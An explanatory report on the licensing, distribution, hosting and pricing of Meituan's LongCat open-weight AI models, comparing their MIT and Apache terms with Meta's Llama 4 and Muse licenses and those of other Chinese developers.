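# Licensing and open-weight distribution of Meituan's LongCat models

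## The LongCat models and their MIT license

LongCat is a family of AI models from Meituan, a Chinese company whose main business is food delivery and other local services. Meituan published the first of them in September 2025 and the newest, LongCat-2.5, in November 2026. Most are large language models, which read and write text and code. Others produce images, video or speech. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face or GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. Nearly all carry the MIT license, a text of fewer than 200 words from the 1980s that places almost no limits on use.

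Models are not Meituan's main trade. Its chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors on 28 August 2026 that the company would not become a "token factory" and that its models would support its existing business, as Qin (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, reported. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers charge for a model's work.)

These are the main language-model releases. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and all six models use only some of them to process each token.

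| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | September 2025 | 560 billion | about 27 billion | Chat and tool use |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | September 2025 | 560 billion | about 27 billion | Step-by-step reasoning |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni | November 2025 | 560 billion | about 27 billion | Text, images, video and sound |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | January 2026 | 68.5 billion | about 3 billion | Smaller model for coding and tool use |
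| LongCat-2.0 | 30 June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | Coding and long tasks |
| LongCat-2.5 | 2 November 2026 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | The same, with images and video as input |

China Economic Review's *Meituan enters open-source AI race* reported that Flash-Chat was released simultaneously on GitHub, Hugging Face and Meituan's own site. The table gives the announcement date for the two largest models. ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026) reported that LongCat-2.0 launched with its weights still to come. The weights of LongCat-2.5 followed on 9 November, a week after its launch, according to Franzen's *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision* (2026).

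### Open weights and open source

A model's parameters are more commonly called its weights. With the weights and a program to run them, a company can use the model on its own machines, train it further on its own data, compress it or study its internals. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though its developer may still keep the training data and training program private.

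Open source AI is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI systems in October 2024. A system qualifies if its developer releases the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, and leaves everyone free to use, study, change and share it. Journalists often use the phrase more loosely. Yicai's *美团LongCat-2.5开源* (2026), for example, is a short item about a release of weights under the MIT license, and its headline uses the Chinese word for "open source".

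### The license clause by clause

The MIT license gives anyone who obtains a copy of the software and its documentation free permission to deal in it "without restriction". This includes the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell copies. For an AI model, modifying includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. Sublicensing means that a recipient can pass the model on under different terms, including closed ones. Some other open-source licenses, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes. The MIT license has no such rule, so a developer who improves a LongCat model does not have to release the improved weights. Open Source For You's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat-2.0 Under MIT License* drew attention to the freedom to build the model into proprietary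 products.

The license's only condition is that anyone who passes on copies of the software, or a substantial portion of it, must include the copyright notice and the license text. A small text file beside the weights is enough. The condition doesn't apply to a company that keeps the model on its own servers and sends its customers only the answers, because the company hands over no copy.

The last part, in capital letters, is a disclaimer. It provides the software "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for sale, suits any particular purpose or infringes nobody's rights, and it excludes the authors' liability for damage. The lack of a warranty against infringement matters more for a language model than for most programs, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of other people's writing. If a publisher sued a LongCat user over text that the weights reproduce, the license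 would not oblige Meituan to help.

Several terms that appear in other model licenses, Meta's Llama license among them, are absent from MIT:

- an acceptable use policy, that is, a list of forbidden purposes;
- a number of users or an amount of revenue above which a company must ask for a separate license;
- a country or region where nobody may use the model;
- a ban on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

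There is no termination clause either, and no choice of law. Meituan can put its next model under stricter terms, but MIT gives it no procedure for recalling the copies that people already have. (Meituan's hosted service has terms of its own, which are separate from the license on the weights.)

The MIT license is an old text written for software, whereas model weights are tables of numbers produced by training. Many countries have not settled whether copyright protects such numbers. If it does, the license gives users the permission they need. If it does not, they need no copyright permission, and the duty to keep the license notice may be hard to enforce. In either case, copyright does not prevent someone from running the model.

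Meituan said in its announcement of the LongCat-2.5 weights that users could deploy the model commercially and train it further without extra authorization, according to Yicai.

### What the model cards add

Meituan uses much the same legal wording across its model cards, the pages on which a developer describes a model, its test results and its license. In the card for *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, Meituan places the whole repository under the MIT license, "including both the model weights and the source code". Outside contributions to the repository also come under MIT unless the contributors state otherwise. Under the card's terms, the license grants no rights to use Meituan's trademarks or patents.

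In the "Usage Considerations" section of the model card, Meituan warns that the model was not designed or fully evaluated for every possible application. It says developers should take into account known weaknesses, such as uneven performance across languages, and check accuracy, safety and fairness before using the model in sensitive settings. Developers and downstream users are responsible for obeying the law, including rules on data protection, privacy and content safety. Meituan also states that nothing in the card alters or restricts the terms of the MIT license.

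Because of that closing statement, the warnings read as advice, not conditions. A hospital that skipped the fairness check might harm patients or break the law, but it would not lose its license to the model. The sentence on legal compliance changes little, since the law applies to users whether or not the model card mentions it.

The card for *LongCat-2.0* differs in that Meituan places "the model weights" under MIT and does not mention source code. The Chinese version of the card, on GitCode, has the same wording. The omission probably matters little, because both cards refer to a license file in the repository, and such a file ordinarily covers everything stored beside it. Still, Meituan's sample code for LongCat-2.0 includes a setting that allows Python files from the repository to run on the user's machine, so a company that copies those files into a product should read the license file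 and not rely on the card's summary.

### Models with other terms

Besides the six language models, Meituan has published models for images, video and sound. *LongCat-Video*, which has 13.6 billion parameters, generates video, and *LongCat-Video-Avatar* animates a speaking person from a recording. *LongCat-Next* handles text, images and sound in one model. *LongCat-AudioDiT* produces speech, and *LongCat-Audio-Codec* converts speech into tokens for other models and converts tokens back into speech. *LongCat-Image*, which has 6 billion parameters, generates images from descriptions in Chinese or English.

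| Model | License | What the license statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Chat, Flash-Lite, Next, AudioDiT | MIT | Weights and source code |
| Flash-Omni, Video, Video-Avatar, LongCat-2.0 | MIT | Weights |
| LongCat-2.5 | MIT | Weights, as Franzen reported |
| Audio-Codec | MIT | Code and models, with rules of conduct |
| Image, Image-Dev, Image-Edit | Apache 2.0 | The model as a whole |

The card for Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Omni*, from late 2025, already has the narrower wording, but the card for *LongCat-Flash-Lite*, from a few months later, has the broader wording again, so the narrower wording does not follow a trend over time.

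LongCat models generally come without use restrictions, but Audio-Codec is an exception. After describing the MIT license, Meituan tells users not to create or share content that breaks the law, harms individuals, spreads misinformation or targets vulnerable groups, and not to spread personal information with harmful intent. The model card also lacks the usual statement that nothing in it restricts the MIT terms. It is doubtful that the usage rules bind anyone, because they stand outside the license text, which permits dealing "without restriction". But they appear under the heading "License", and a careful user would treat them as part of the terms.

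The image models are the only LongCat family that doesn't use the MIT license. Meituan releases LongCat-Image under Apache 2.0 and gives the same label to the repositories of *LongCat-Image-Dev*, an unfinished version for developers to train further, and *LongCat-Image-Edit*, which alters existing pictures. Apache 2.0 is also permissive and forbids no uses, but anyone who distributes a changed version must mark the files they changed and include any file of attribution notices. Unlike MIT, it explicitly grants users a patent license.

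### The patent question

A patent owner can stop others from using an invention even if they copied nothing. In a language model, the inventions would be methods of computation. LongCat-2.0, for example, depends on a method Meituan calls LongCat Sparse Attention, which reduces computation on long inputs by selecting which earlier tokens the model attends to. Everyone who runs the model uses this method, so if Meituan held a patent on it, permission to copy the weights would not by itself protect users from a patent claim.

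Apache 2.0 explicitly covers patents. Each contributor grants users a free license to any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes, and a user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the same work loses that license. The MIT license does not mention patents, and lawyers disagree about whether it grants a patent license implicitly.

Some lawyers argue that the MIT license includes an implied patent license because it permits people to "use" and "sell" the software. Patent law reserves both acts to the owner, whereas copyright law has no general right over use, so the words would be odd in a license confined to copyright. Under well-established American law, someone who grants a right also may not take it back by another route, so a company that lets anyone run its model would have trouble suing people for running it. Other lawyers reply that courts infer patent licenses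 reluctantly, from the facts of each case, and that the rules vary by country. Even a court that found a patent license might limit it to the model as released and exclude later modifications.

Meituan's reservation of patent rights supports the view that the MIT license includes no implied patent license, since it is hard to infer a grant from a company that denies making one. But the same model card promises not to restrict the MIT terms. If MIT does include an implied patent license, the reservation conflicts with that promise by removing it. If not, the reservation only describes the license correctly. The card therefore does little to settle the dispute. A company with money at stake is safer assuming that it has no patent license from Meituan for the language models. LongCat-Image is a better choice in this respect because its Apache 2.0 license includes one.

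### What Meituan did not publish

The largest omission is the training data. In the LongCat-2.0 card, Meituan reports more than 35 trillion training tokens and adds that the model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of very long texts, but does not list any sources. For LongCat-2.5, Qin reports several trillion tokens of long-text training, also without giving the sources.

Meituan's LongCat page on Hugging Face at one point listed 19 datasets and 19 models. Most of the datasets on display were benchmarks, such as AMO-Bench, with 50 items, and UNO-Bench, with about 3,700. One, R-HORIZON-training-data, contained training data from a research project much smaller in scale than the training of a LongCat model.

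The release of code is similarly limited. The language-model cards direct users to software for running the models, chiefly SGLang, an open-source program for serving them, but offer no program for training them from scratch. Meituan does describe its methods, though. In the Flash-Chat card, it says its engineers tuned settings on small models, carried them over to the large one, and grew the full model from a version half its size. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) includes an overview of data strategies. Another laboratory can learn from these accounts but could not use them to repeat the training.

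Meituan releases more material with its image models. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) announces the release of checkpoints from the middle and end of training, along with "the entire toolchain of training procedure". However, the LongCat-Image repository doesn't list code for the first and most expensive stage of training. It lists code for several kinds of fine-tuning and for training the editing model.

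The Open Source Initiative's definition has separate requirements for weights, code and data information, so LongCat can pass some and fail others:

| Requirement | Language models | LongCat-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use, study, change and share | Met | Met |
| Weights under an approved license | Met (MIT) | Met (Apache 2.0) |
| Complete code for training and running | Not met: code for running only | Partly met |
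| Detailed information on training data | Not met | Doubtful |

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires a developer to describe all of its training data, including where the data came from and how it was selected and filtered, and to list the parts that others can download or buy. The developer does not have to release the data itself, but the description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A token count and a summary of methods fall well short of that, so the LongCat language models are open-weight models under a permissive license, not open source AI as the Initiative defines it. For the image models, Meituan claims that every stage is reproducible, from data curation onward, but the repository's main page has no list of data sources.

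### An example: selling a fine-tuned LongCat-2.5

Suppose a software company downloads LongCat-2.5, fine-tunes it on insurance claims and sells the result to insurers under a brand of its own.

If the company delivers the weights to its customers, it must include Meituan's copyright notice and the MIT text. It has no license to the trademarks, so it needs a product name that does not trade on "LongCat" or "Meituan", though trademark law generally allows it to state truthfully that the product derives from LongCat-2.5. The company is also responsible for its own compliance with the law, starting with the privacy rules that apply to the claims it used for training. Because Meituan has disclaimed all liability, the company should expect to be solely responsible for the product's mistakes, and insurers will probably want someone to provide a warranty.

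The list of things it may skip is longer. The company need not:

- ask Meituan for permission, notify it or pay it;
- publish the fine-tuned weights or the claims data;
- mention LongCat in its advertising or in the product's name;
- offer its customers the MIT terms for its own additions, or impose a use policy on them;
- come back for a new license if the product reaches millions of users.

The patent position remains uncertain, assuming that Meituan kept the reservation from the LongCat-2.0 card when it published LongCat-2.5. The risk that a third party finds its copyrighted text in the model's output also remains uncertain.

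A smaller doubt is whether the company must include the license notice with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, and nobody has fixed the point at which the result stops containing a "substantial portion" of the original. The company would be unwise to omit the notice on those grounds, since including a text file removes the problem. If the company instead trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that customers load on top of a LongCat-2.5 they download themselves, the adapter may contain none of Meituan's weights. In that case, the company has probably distributed nothing that the license covers.

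## How the models are distributed, hosted and priced

The MIT license applies to copies of the weights, but many people who use LongCat never obtain a copy. They type into Meituan's chat site, or their software sends requests to a model running on someone else's computers, an arrangement known as a hosted API. The main routes are these:

| Route | What the user gets | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
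| Hugging Face | Weights and model card | The user |
| ModelScope, GitCode | The same, on Chinese sites | The user |
| GitHub | Descriptions, license files, some code and reports | The user |
| longcat.ai | A chat page | Meituan |
| LongCat API Platform | Paid access for software | Meituan |
| SiliconFlow, Atlas Cloud | Paid access for software | The hosting company |

### Repositories and mirrors

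Meituan offers LongCat-2.0 on Hugging Face in two formats. The BF16 version, which uses two bytes for each parameter, takes up 3.55 terabytes. The FP8 version, which uses one byte for most of them, takes up 2.05 terabytes. These sizes come from *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026), a review that compares Meituan's announcements with the files it released. The review ends with an advertisement for Nugraha's employer, eesel, which sells AI for customer support, but most of the findings concern files that anyone can inspect.

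In August 2026, Nugraha found only a description, the license and three images in the GitHub repository for LongCat-2.0, about one megabyte in all. Meituan had published a blog post about the model but no technical report, although it had written reports for Flash-Omni and LongCat-Image.

Meituan's Chinese model card on GitCode, a code-hosting site, links to ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face. Users in mainland China need these mirrors because they often cannot reach Hugging Face directly.

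Meituan advertises that LongCat-2.0 can handle a million tokens at once, and its API accepts that many. But Nugraha found that the configuration file supplied with the downloadable weights sets a limit of 262,144, which users have to change if they want more. The Hugging Face page gives sample code for loading the model with Transformers, a widely used software library, but in August this failed because the configuration lacked a required entry. SGLang was the only program Nugraha found that could run the model.

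### The launches of LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-2.5

For both of its largest models, Meituan opened the hosted service first and published the weights about a week later.

| | LongCat-2.0 | LongCat-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Late April 2026, as "Owl Alpha" | 25 September 2026, as a preview |
| Announcement | 30 June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Weights | 6 July 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Wait for the weights | 6 days | 7 days |

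Owl Alpha was a free model of undisclosed origin on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Users suspected that it was LongCat-2.0. One compared it with a preview on Meituan's API and reported the same response time, dialogue and million-token limit. OpenRouter withdrew it on 30 June, the day Meituan announced LongCat-2.0. Nugraha also noticed that a sample response in Meituan's API documentation gives the model's name as "OWL". Meituan had not acknowledged the connection by early August, so the evidence for it, though considerable, is circumstantial. The trial was large enough to be useful to a developer, as one user reported putting more than 3.6 billion tokens through the model.

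Some outlets described LongCat-2.0 as open-sourced before anyone could download it. ComfyUI Wiki's launch article, for instance, was headlined "Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0". Caixin's *美团大模型LongCat-2.0开源* (2026) dates the open-source release to 6 July and adds that Chinese chip makers announced they had adapted their hardware to run the model.

The LongCat-2.5 launch caused less confusion. LongCat-2.5-Preview appeared on the API on 25 September, according to TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026). When Meituan announced the finished model, TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) reported that the chat service and API were available and that the GitHub and Hugging Face releases would follow.

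A week's wait for the weights makes little difference to most users, but it briefly leaves Meituan as the only possible seller. Announcing that weights are coming also doesn't grant a license, so until 6 July Meituan could have chosen different terms for LongCat-2.0 or withheld the weights.

### The API, from free quota to paid use

Meituan released the weights of its first model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, before it opened the API. The *LongCat Official Change Log* (2026), a summary of Meituan's release notes by the browser maker Tabbit, dates the open-source release to 29 August 2025 and the start of the API to 5 September. Press reports date the open-source release slightly later.

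At first, developers could use the API for free within a daily quota. Toolnavs, a directory of AI tools, put the quota at 500,000 tokens per account in its report on Meituan's December 2025 upgrade. Developers could apply to raise it to 5 million, and unused tokens did not carry over to the next day. At the discounted prices Meituan later set for LongCat-2.0, 500,000 tokens would cost between 15 and 60 cents, depending on the mix of input and output.

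In the December upgrade, Meituan improved the hosted Flash-Chat and extended its limit to 256,000 tokens but kept the model's name. The model card for the downloadable Flash-Chat still listed 128,000. Researchers who test the API may therefore be studying a different version from those who test the weights.

On 29 May 2026 Meituan withdrew six older models from the API, including Flash-Chat, Flash-Thinking, Flash-Lite and Flash-Omni, and advised developers to apply for a preview of LongCat-2.0. Programs that called the old models stopped working until someone updated them, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep using the models. According to Tabbit, billing began on 30 June 2026, the day Meituan announced LongCat-2.0.

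The API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a developer with a program written for either company can switch to LongCat by changing the address, the access key and the model's name. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 API Platform Quick Start* gives the maximum output as 131,072 tokens and notes that LongCat-2.0 accepts only text. LongCat-2.5 also accepts images and video. Franzen points out that the documented way to submit a video is by web address, which is awkward for a company whose screen recordings are private.

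The compatibility has gaps. Nugraha counted seven supported settings for LongCat-2.0 and found no way to make the model answer in a fixed data format such as JSON. The model also requires a different format from OpenAI's for the details of a tool call (a request to run another program), so some existing software needs an adapter.

### Prices

Meituan launched LongCat-2.0 with a list price and a lower "limited-time" price. These are the rates per million tokens:

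| | List price | Discounted price |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $0.75 (¥5) | $0.30 (¥2) |
| Cached input | $0.015 (¥0.10) | $0.006 (¥0.04) |
| Output | $2.95 (¥20) | $1.20 (¥8) |

Cached input is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse, such as the unchanged files in a programming project.

These figures match across several independent records. LLM Reference (2026), a model directory, listed the discounted dollar prices on 30 June. The documentation for OpenClaw, an AI agent program, gave the dollar list prices in July. On 4 August, Nugraha reported the list and discounted prices in dollars and yuan, but found no end date for the discount. Tabbit copied the yuan prices from Meituan's documentation on 18 August. In November, Franzen described LongCat-2.5's API rates as discounted and relatively inexpensive.

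Suppose a company uses LongCat-2.0 to process 100 million tokens of uncached input and produce 20 million tokens of output:

| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted price | 100 × $0.30 = $30 | 20 × $1.20 = $24 | $54 |
| List price | 100 × $0.75 = $75 | 20 × $2.95 = $59 | $134 |

Without the discount, the bill would be about two and a half times as high. If the service could reuse 80 million of the input tokens from its cache, the total would fall to about $30 with the discount and $75 without it. Customers cannot easily check this saving because the API's responses do not include the number of tokens that came from the cache.

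LongCat-2.0 reasons before it answers unless the developer turns this off, and Meituan charges for the reasoning as output. On OpenRouter, Nugraha found that 2.03 million of 2.16 million output tokens (about 94%) were reasoning. A company that budgets only for the text of the answers could end up paying many times what it expected for output.

According to Nugraha, Meituan charges a flat rate per token for requests of up to a million tokens, whereas Google doubles the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI doubles that of GPT-5.6 Sol above 272,000. However, LongCat-2.0 has a higher list price than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model of similar size that also carries the MIT license. DeepSeek charges $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, so the example would cost about $61.

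Meituan also sells prepaid token packs. Tabbit cites an offer from 3 August 2026 of 50 million tokens for $4.90. Meituan sold the packs in limited numbers at four fixed times a day, and they expired after 30 days.

The payment methods may be a bigger obstacle than the price for customers outside China. They can register with an email address, but Nugraha found only two payment methods in Meituan's documentation, WeChat and Alipay.

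### Third-party hosts

Since the MIT license allows anyone to run the models commercially, other companies can sell access without paying Meituan. In August 2026, SiliconFlow's page for LongCat-2.0 showed Meituan's list prices of $0.75, $0.015 and $2.95. The page marked fine-tuning as unsupported, so a customer who wants to modify the model, as the license permits, has to use another provider or work with the weights directly.

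Atlas Cloud offered the older Flash-Chat in December 2025 at $0.20 for input and $0.80 for output. By August 2026 it was also the only company serving LongCat-2.0 through OpenRouter, which Nugraha considered the practical choice for most teams outside China.

By August, there was little sign of price competition among hosts, which could in principle hold prices down if Meituan ended its discount. There were few hosts, and one charged exactly Meituan's list price. The model's size is a likely reason for the limited competition.

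### Running the weights on one's own hardware

LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-2.5 each have 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, not counting working space. The FP8 files for LongCat-2.0 are larger, at 2.05 terabytes, probably because some parts use more than one byte per parameter. All the parameters must be quickly accessible because the model uses a different small share of them for each token.

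In the model card, Meituan refers users of graphics processors (GPUs) to a guide by the developers of SGLang. The SGLang guide, *LongCat 2.0*, describes these configurations for the FP8 version:

| Nvidia processor | Number | Machines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8 | 1 | Tested from start to finish |
| B200 | 16 | 2 | Suggested layout |
| H200 | 16 | 2 | Suggested layout |
| H20 | 16 | 2 | Suggested layout |

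Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. Nugraha calculated that the weights and a reserve leave about 69 gigabytes for requests in progress. That is enough for roughly six requests at the full 262,144 tokens, or 64 requests of about 24,000 tokens each.

Nugraha could not see how the H20 layout would work, since sixteen H20s with 96 gigabytes each don't have enough memory for the weights. The SGLang developers may have meant a later version of the chip with 141 gigabytes, which would fit. LMSYS (2025), the group behind SGLang, specified the 141-gigabyte version in its instructions for the older LongCat-Flash, which has 560 billion parameters and needed only eight of the chips.

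Spheron, a company that rents out processors, listed eight B300s at $46.48 an hour in July 2026. That comes to about $33,500 for 30 days, excluding staff costs. The same money would buy 250 jobs like the one in the example at Meituan's list price, or 620 at the discounted price. To beat the list price, the rented machine would have to run around the clock and finish each job in less than three hours. It would need to generate more than 1,900 tokens a second while processing five times as many input tokens.

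Cost is a poor reason for most companies to run LongCat-2.0 themselves. Better reasons are to keep confidential data on their own machines, to fine-tune the model, or to keep access to the version they depend on if a host withdraws it.

Compression can reduce the hardware requirement. For its own service, Meituan stores much of LongCat-2.5 at four bits per parameter. Qin reports that this raised throughput by about 40% over an eight-bit version, with comparable performance on the tests Meituan ran. Spheron estimates that a four-bit LongCat-2.0 would need 968 gigabytes and would run on eight H200s at $14.16 an hour, though the SGLang guide has no recipe for this. Volunteers have compressed LongCat-2.0 further, as in pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit* for Apple computers, but the smallest community version that Nugraha found with all of the model's components took up 512 gigabytes, too much for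 a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory. LongCat-Flash-Lite is more realistic for a small laboratory, since its 68.5 billion parameters need about 69 gigabytes at eight bits (one byte) each.

### Terms of the hosted service

Meituan's terms of use are a contract with anyone who uses its chat site or API. They can govern what Meituan does with customers' text, which purposes it forbids and what customers may do with the outputs. The MIT license applies to the downloaded weights and does not affect these terms.

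Searches found no public terms page for the hosted service, so its rules on data, permitted uses and outputs remain unconfirmed. Nugraha read the API platform's FAQ in August 2026 and found nothing about how long Meituan keeps customers' text, whether it trains models on that text or which country its servers are in. A hospital or bank would need this information before sending personal data, although its absence is not evidence of misuse.

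Customers who use the models through another host are subject to that company's terms instead of Meituan's. According to Nugraha, Atlas Cloud's policy allows it to keep prompts and outputs for up to seven days unless the customer has a separate agreement. OpenRouter labels Atlas Cloud as a provider that does not train on customers' data.

The difference between the API contract and the MIT license on the weights could matter in a dispute. If Meituan's API terms banned distillation, for example, a customer who trained a rival model on the API's answers would breach them, and Meituan could close the account. The same customer could then download the weights, generate answers on a rented machine and train on those without breaking the license.

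### Download counts

Hugging Face shows how often users downloaded each model in the past month. The published counts for LongCat vary enormously:

| Model | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image-Edit-Turbo | about 56,900 | April 2026 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | about 1,020 | April 2026 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 71,252 | Late July 2026 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 3,240 | Early August 2026 |
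| LongCat-2.0 | 1,479 | Early September 2026 |

The April figures come from Meituan's organization page and the August figure from Nugraha. The other two figures come from the model cards for Flash-Chat and LongCat-2.0.

The hardware requirements make it plausible that few people host LongCat-2.0 themselves, but the Hugging Face download count leaves out too much to show that the model has few users overall. Hugging Face counts each repository separately, and users following the SGLang guide load the FP8 version, which has its own repository. The count also excludes downloads from ModelScope and downloads of compressed copies made by other people. GitCode's counter for LongCat-2.0 stood at zero in late July. Most importantly, a hosting company may download a model once and then serve thousands of customers.

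Download counts can also overstate the number of users. A company that starts new servers every day may download the same files each time, and automated tests do the same. Flash-Chat's 71,252 downloads therefore can't be read as a count of users, but they do show that people or machines were still downloading the weights two months after Meituan had withdrawn the model from its API.

### Why Meituan builds the models

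Wang Xing told investors that Meituan would not become a "token factory", which may explain why the company gives away weights that were expensive to train. A company that depended on selling access to its models would have little reason to do so. Qin reported that Wang said the long-term value of AI depends on whether it enters real work and solves real problems. Meituan's models were meant to improve the experience of customers and merchants and make the company run more efficiently.

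Meituan built Miaoshou, an AI workbench for merchants, on the LongCat models. It analyzes sales, helps manage shops and carries out tasks with the merchant's permission. Tea-drink chains such as Guming and Yihetang already use it. If Miaoshou brings Meituan more business from restaurants and shops, the company can profit from LongCat even when other developers use the weights for free.

Wang gives a better explanation of why Meituan builds models than of why it publishes them, since the company could run Miaoshou on a private model. Publication may help with recruitment, attract outside improvements and advertise Meituan's engineering. It may also please investors. Caixin noted that Meituan's shares had risen four times in a row since the launch of LongCat-2.0, though other news could have moved the price. Meituan does sell tokens, as its price list and daily sales of token packs show. The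 statement to investors describes a priority and does not commit Meituan to publishing the next model's weights.

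## How the license compares with Llama's and other Chinese developers'

Meituan released the LongCat weights without the kinds of conditions that Meta and several Chinese companies attach to theirs. Developers often change their terms between models, so each license described here applies to a specific release.

### The Llama 4 license

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 under its own license, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The license gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the models, but adds conditions that the MIT License lacks.

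The best-known restriction in Llama's license is a limit on users. A company needs a separate license, which Meta can refuse for any reason, if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in March 2025, the calendar month before the release. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the count includes everyone who uses any of the company's products, including its apps and hardware devices, whether or not those products contain Llama. Because the date is fixed, a company that had 600 million users in March 2025 and has 900 million now does not need Meta's permission. The limit first appeared in Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals.

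Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product or service that contains it, must supply a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document. According to Meta's FAQ, a statement in the first few sentences of an "about" page is prominent enough, but a footnote in a four-page article is not.

Under a separate rule, a developer who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to train another model must begin that model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it. This applies even if the new model contains none of Meta's weights and the developer only used Llama to write some of its training data. Meta banned using Llama 2 and Llama 3 outputs to train other models, but has allowed it since Llama 3.1, with the naming condition.

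The agreement also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, a long list of forbidden uses. Users may not produce spam or fake reviews, pass off the model's output as human work, or hide known dangers of their AI system from the people who use it. They also may not use Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid but may use it for other work.

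A breach of the policy is also a breach of the license. Meta can then terminate the agreement, after which the user must delete the model. The license also ends automatically for anyone who sues claiming that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe their intellectual property, starting on the day they file the suit. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

Under the use policy, Meta does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies whose principal place of business is there. Both published Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, accept images, so the exclusion covers the whole release.

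Whether a company may build on Llama 4 depends on where it has its main office, not on where it uses the model. According to the FAQ, an American company may have developers in its Berlin office work on Llama 4 and sell the resulting product in Germany. A German company may use that product but may not build its own with Llama 4.

### Meta's reasons and the open source objection

In its FAQ, Meta responds to the question "Are Llama models open source?" by calling the license a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. It does not answer yes or no.

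That is a reasonable explanation for the use policy, but it doesn't account for the limit of 700 million users, since a company with many customers is no more likely to misuse a model than one with few. Competition explains the limit better. In 2024, Meta blamed the European exclusion on unpredictable European regulation.

Meta's executives have nevertheless called Llama open source many times, starting with Mark Zuckerberg at the launch of Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative has objected since 2023. Its definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which rules out the user limit and the European exclusion. It also forbids restrictions on fields of use, which rules out the acceptable use policy. Meta could not resolve this objection by publishing its training data.

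In practice, the user limit affects only a few very large companies. But the Initiative's rule is meant to let people build on open-source software without first checking whether they and their intended use are allowed, as they have to do under the Llama license.

OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, an entry in a catalog that rates the openness of AI models, applies a stricter test. It requires licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative to cover the whole project, including the data sources and training code. LongCat's language models would also fail this test, despite their MIT license.

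### Meta's models in 2026

Meta now has a different policy for each of its newer models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and is released under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license in one sentence, as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is withholding the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model.

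Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the Muse license requires products to display "Built with Muse" and users to accept a use policy. A company that takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate license to deploy the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs, which Lambert thinks leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. The license allows internal research and applications.

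The revenue test affects far more companies than the old user limit did, because thousands of companies have revenue of $240 million a year and only a handful have 700 million users. Muse Spark Open's license is therefore more restrictive than Llama 4's for a mid-sized American company, while Muse Glimmer's is less restrictive for everyone.

### Chinese models under MIT or Apache

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi have all released large models under the unmodified MIT license, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5 (Zhipu, February 2026) and MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, December 2025). Alibaba released Qwen3.5 (February 2026) under Apache 2.0.

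DeepSeek at first used a more restrictive license for its weights. When it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it put the code under MIT but the weights under its own model license. That license allowed commercial use but banned certain purposes, including any military use, and required users who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions on recipients. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under plain MIT and expressly allowed distillation. Two months later it did the same for an updated V3. With the switch to MIT, users lost the old license's explicit patent grant.

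Alibaba loosened its terms as well. Its 2024 license for Qwen2.5-72B required a separate license for products with more than 100 million monthly users, as IntuitionLabs noted in a comparison of model licenses. In 2025, Alibaba released its open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which has no such limit. However, it has not released the weights of some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, and sells access to them through its API.

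### Moonshot's "modified MIT" and the Kimi K3 license

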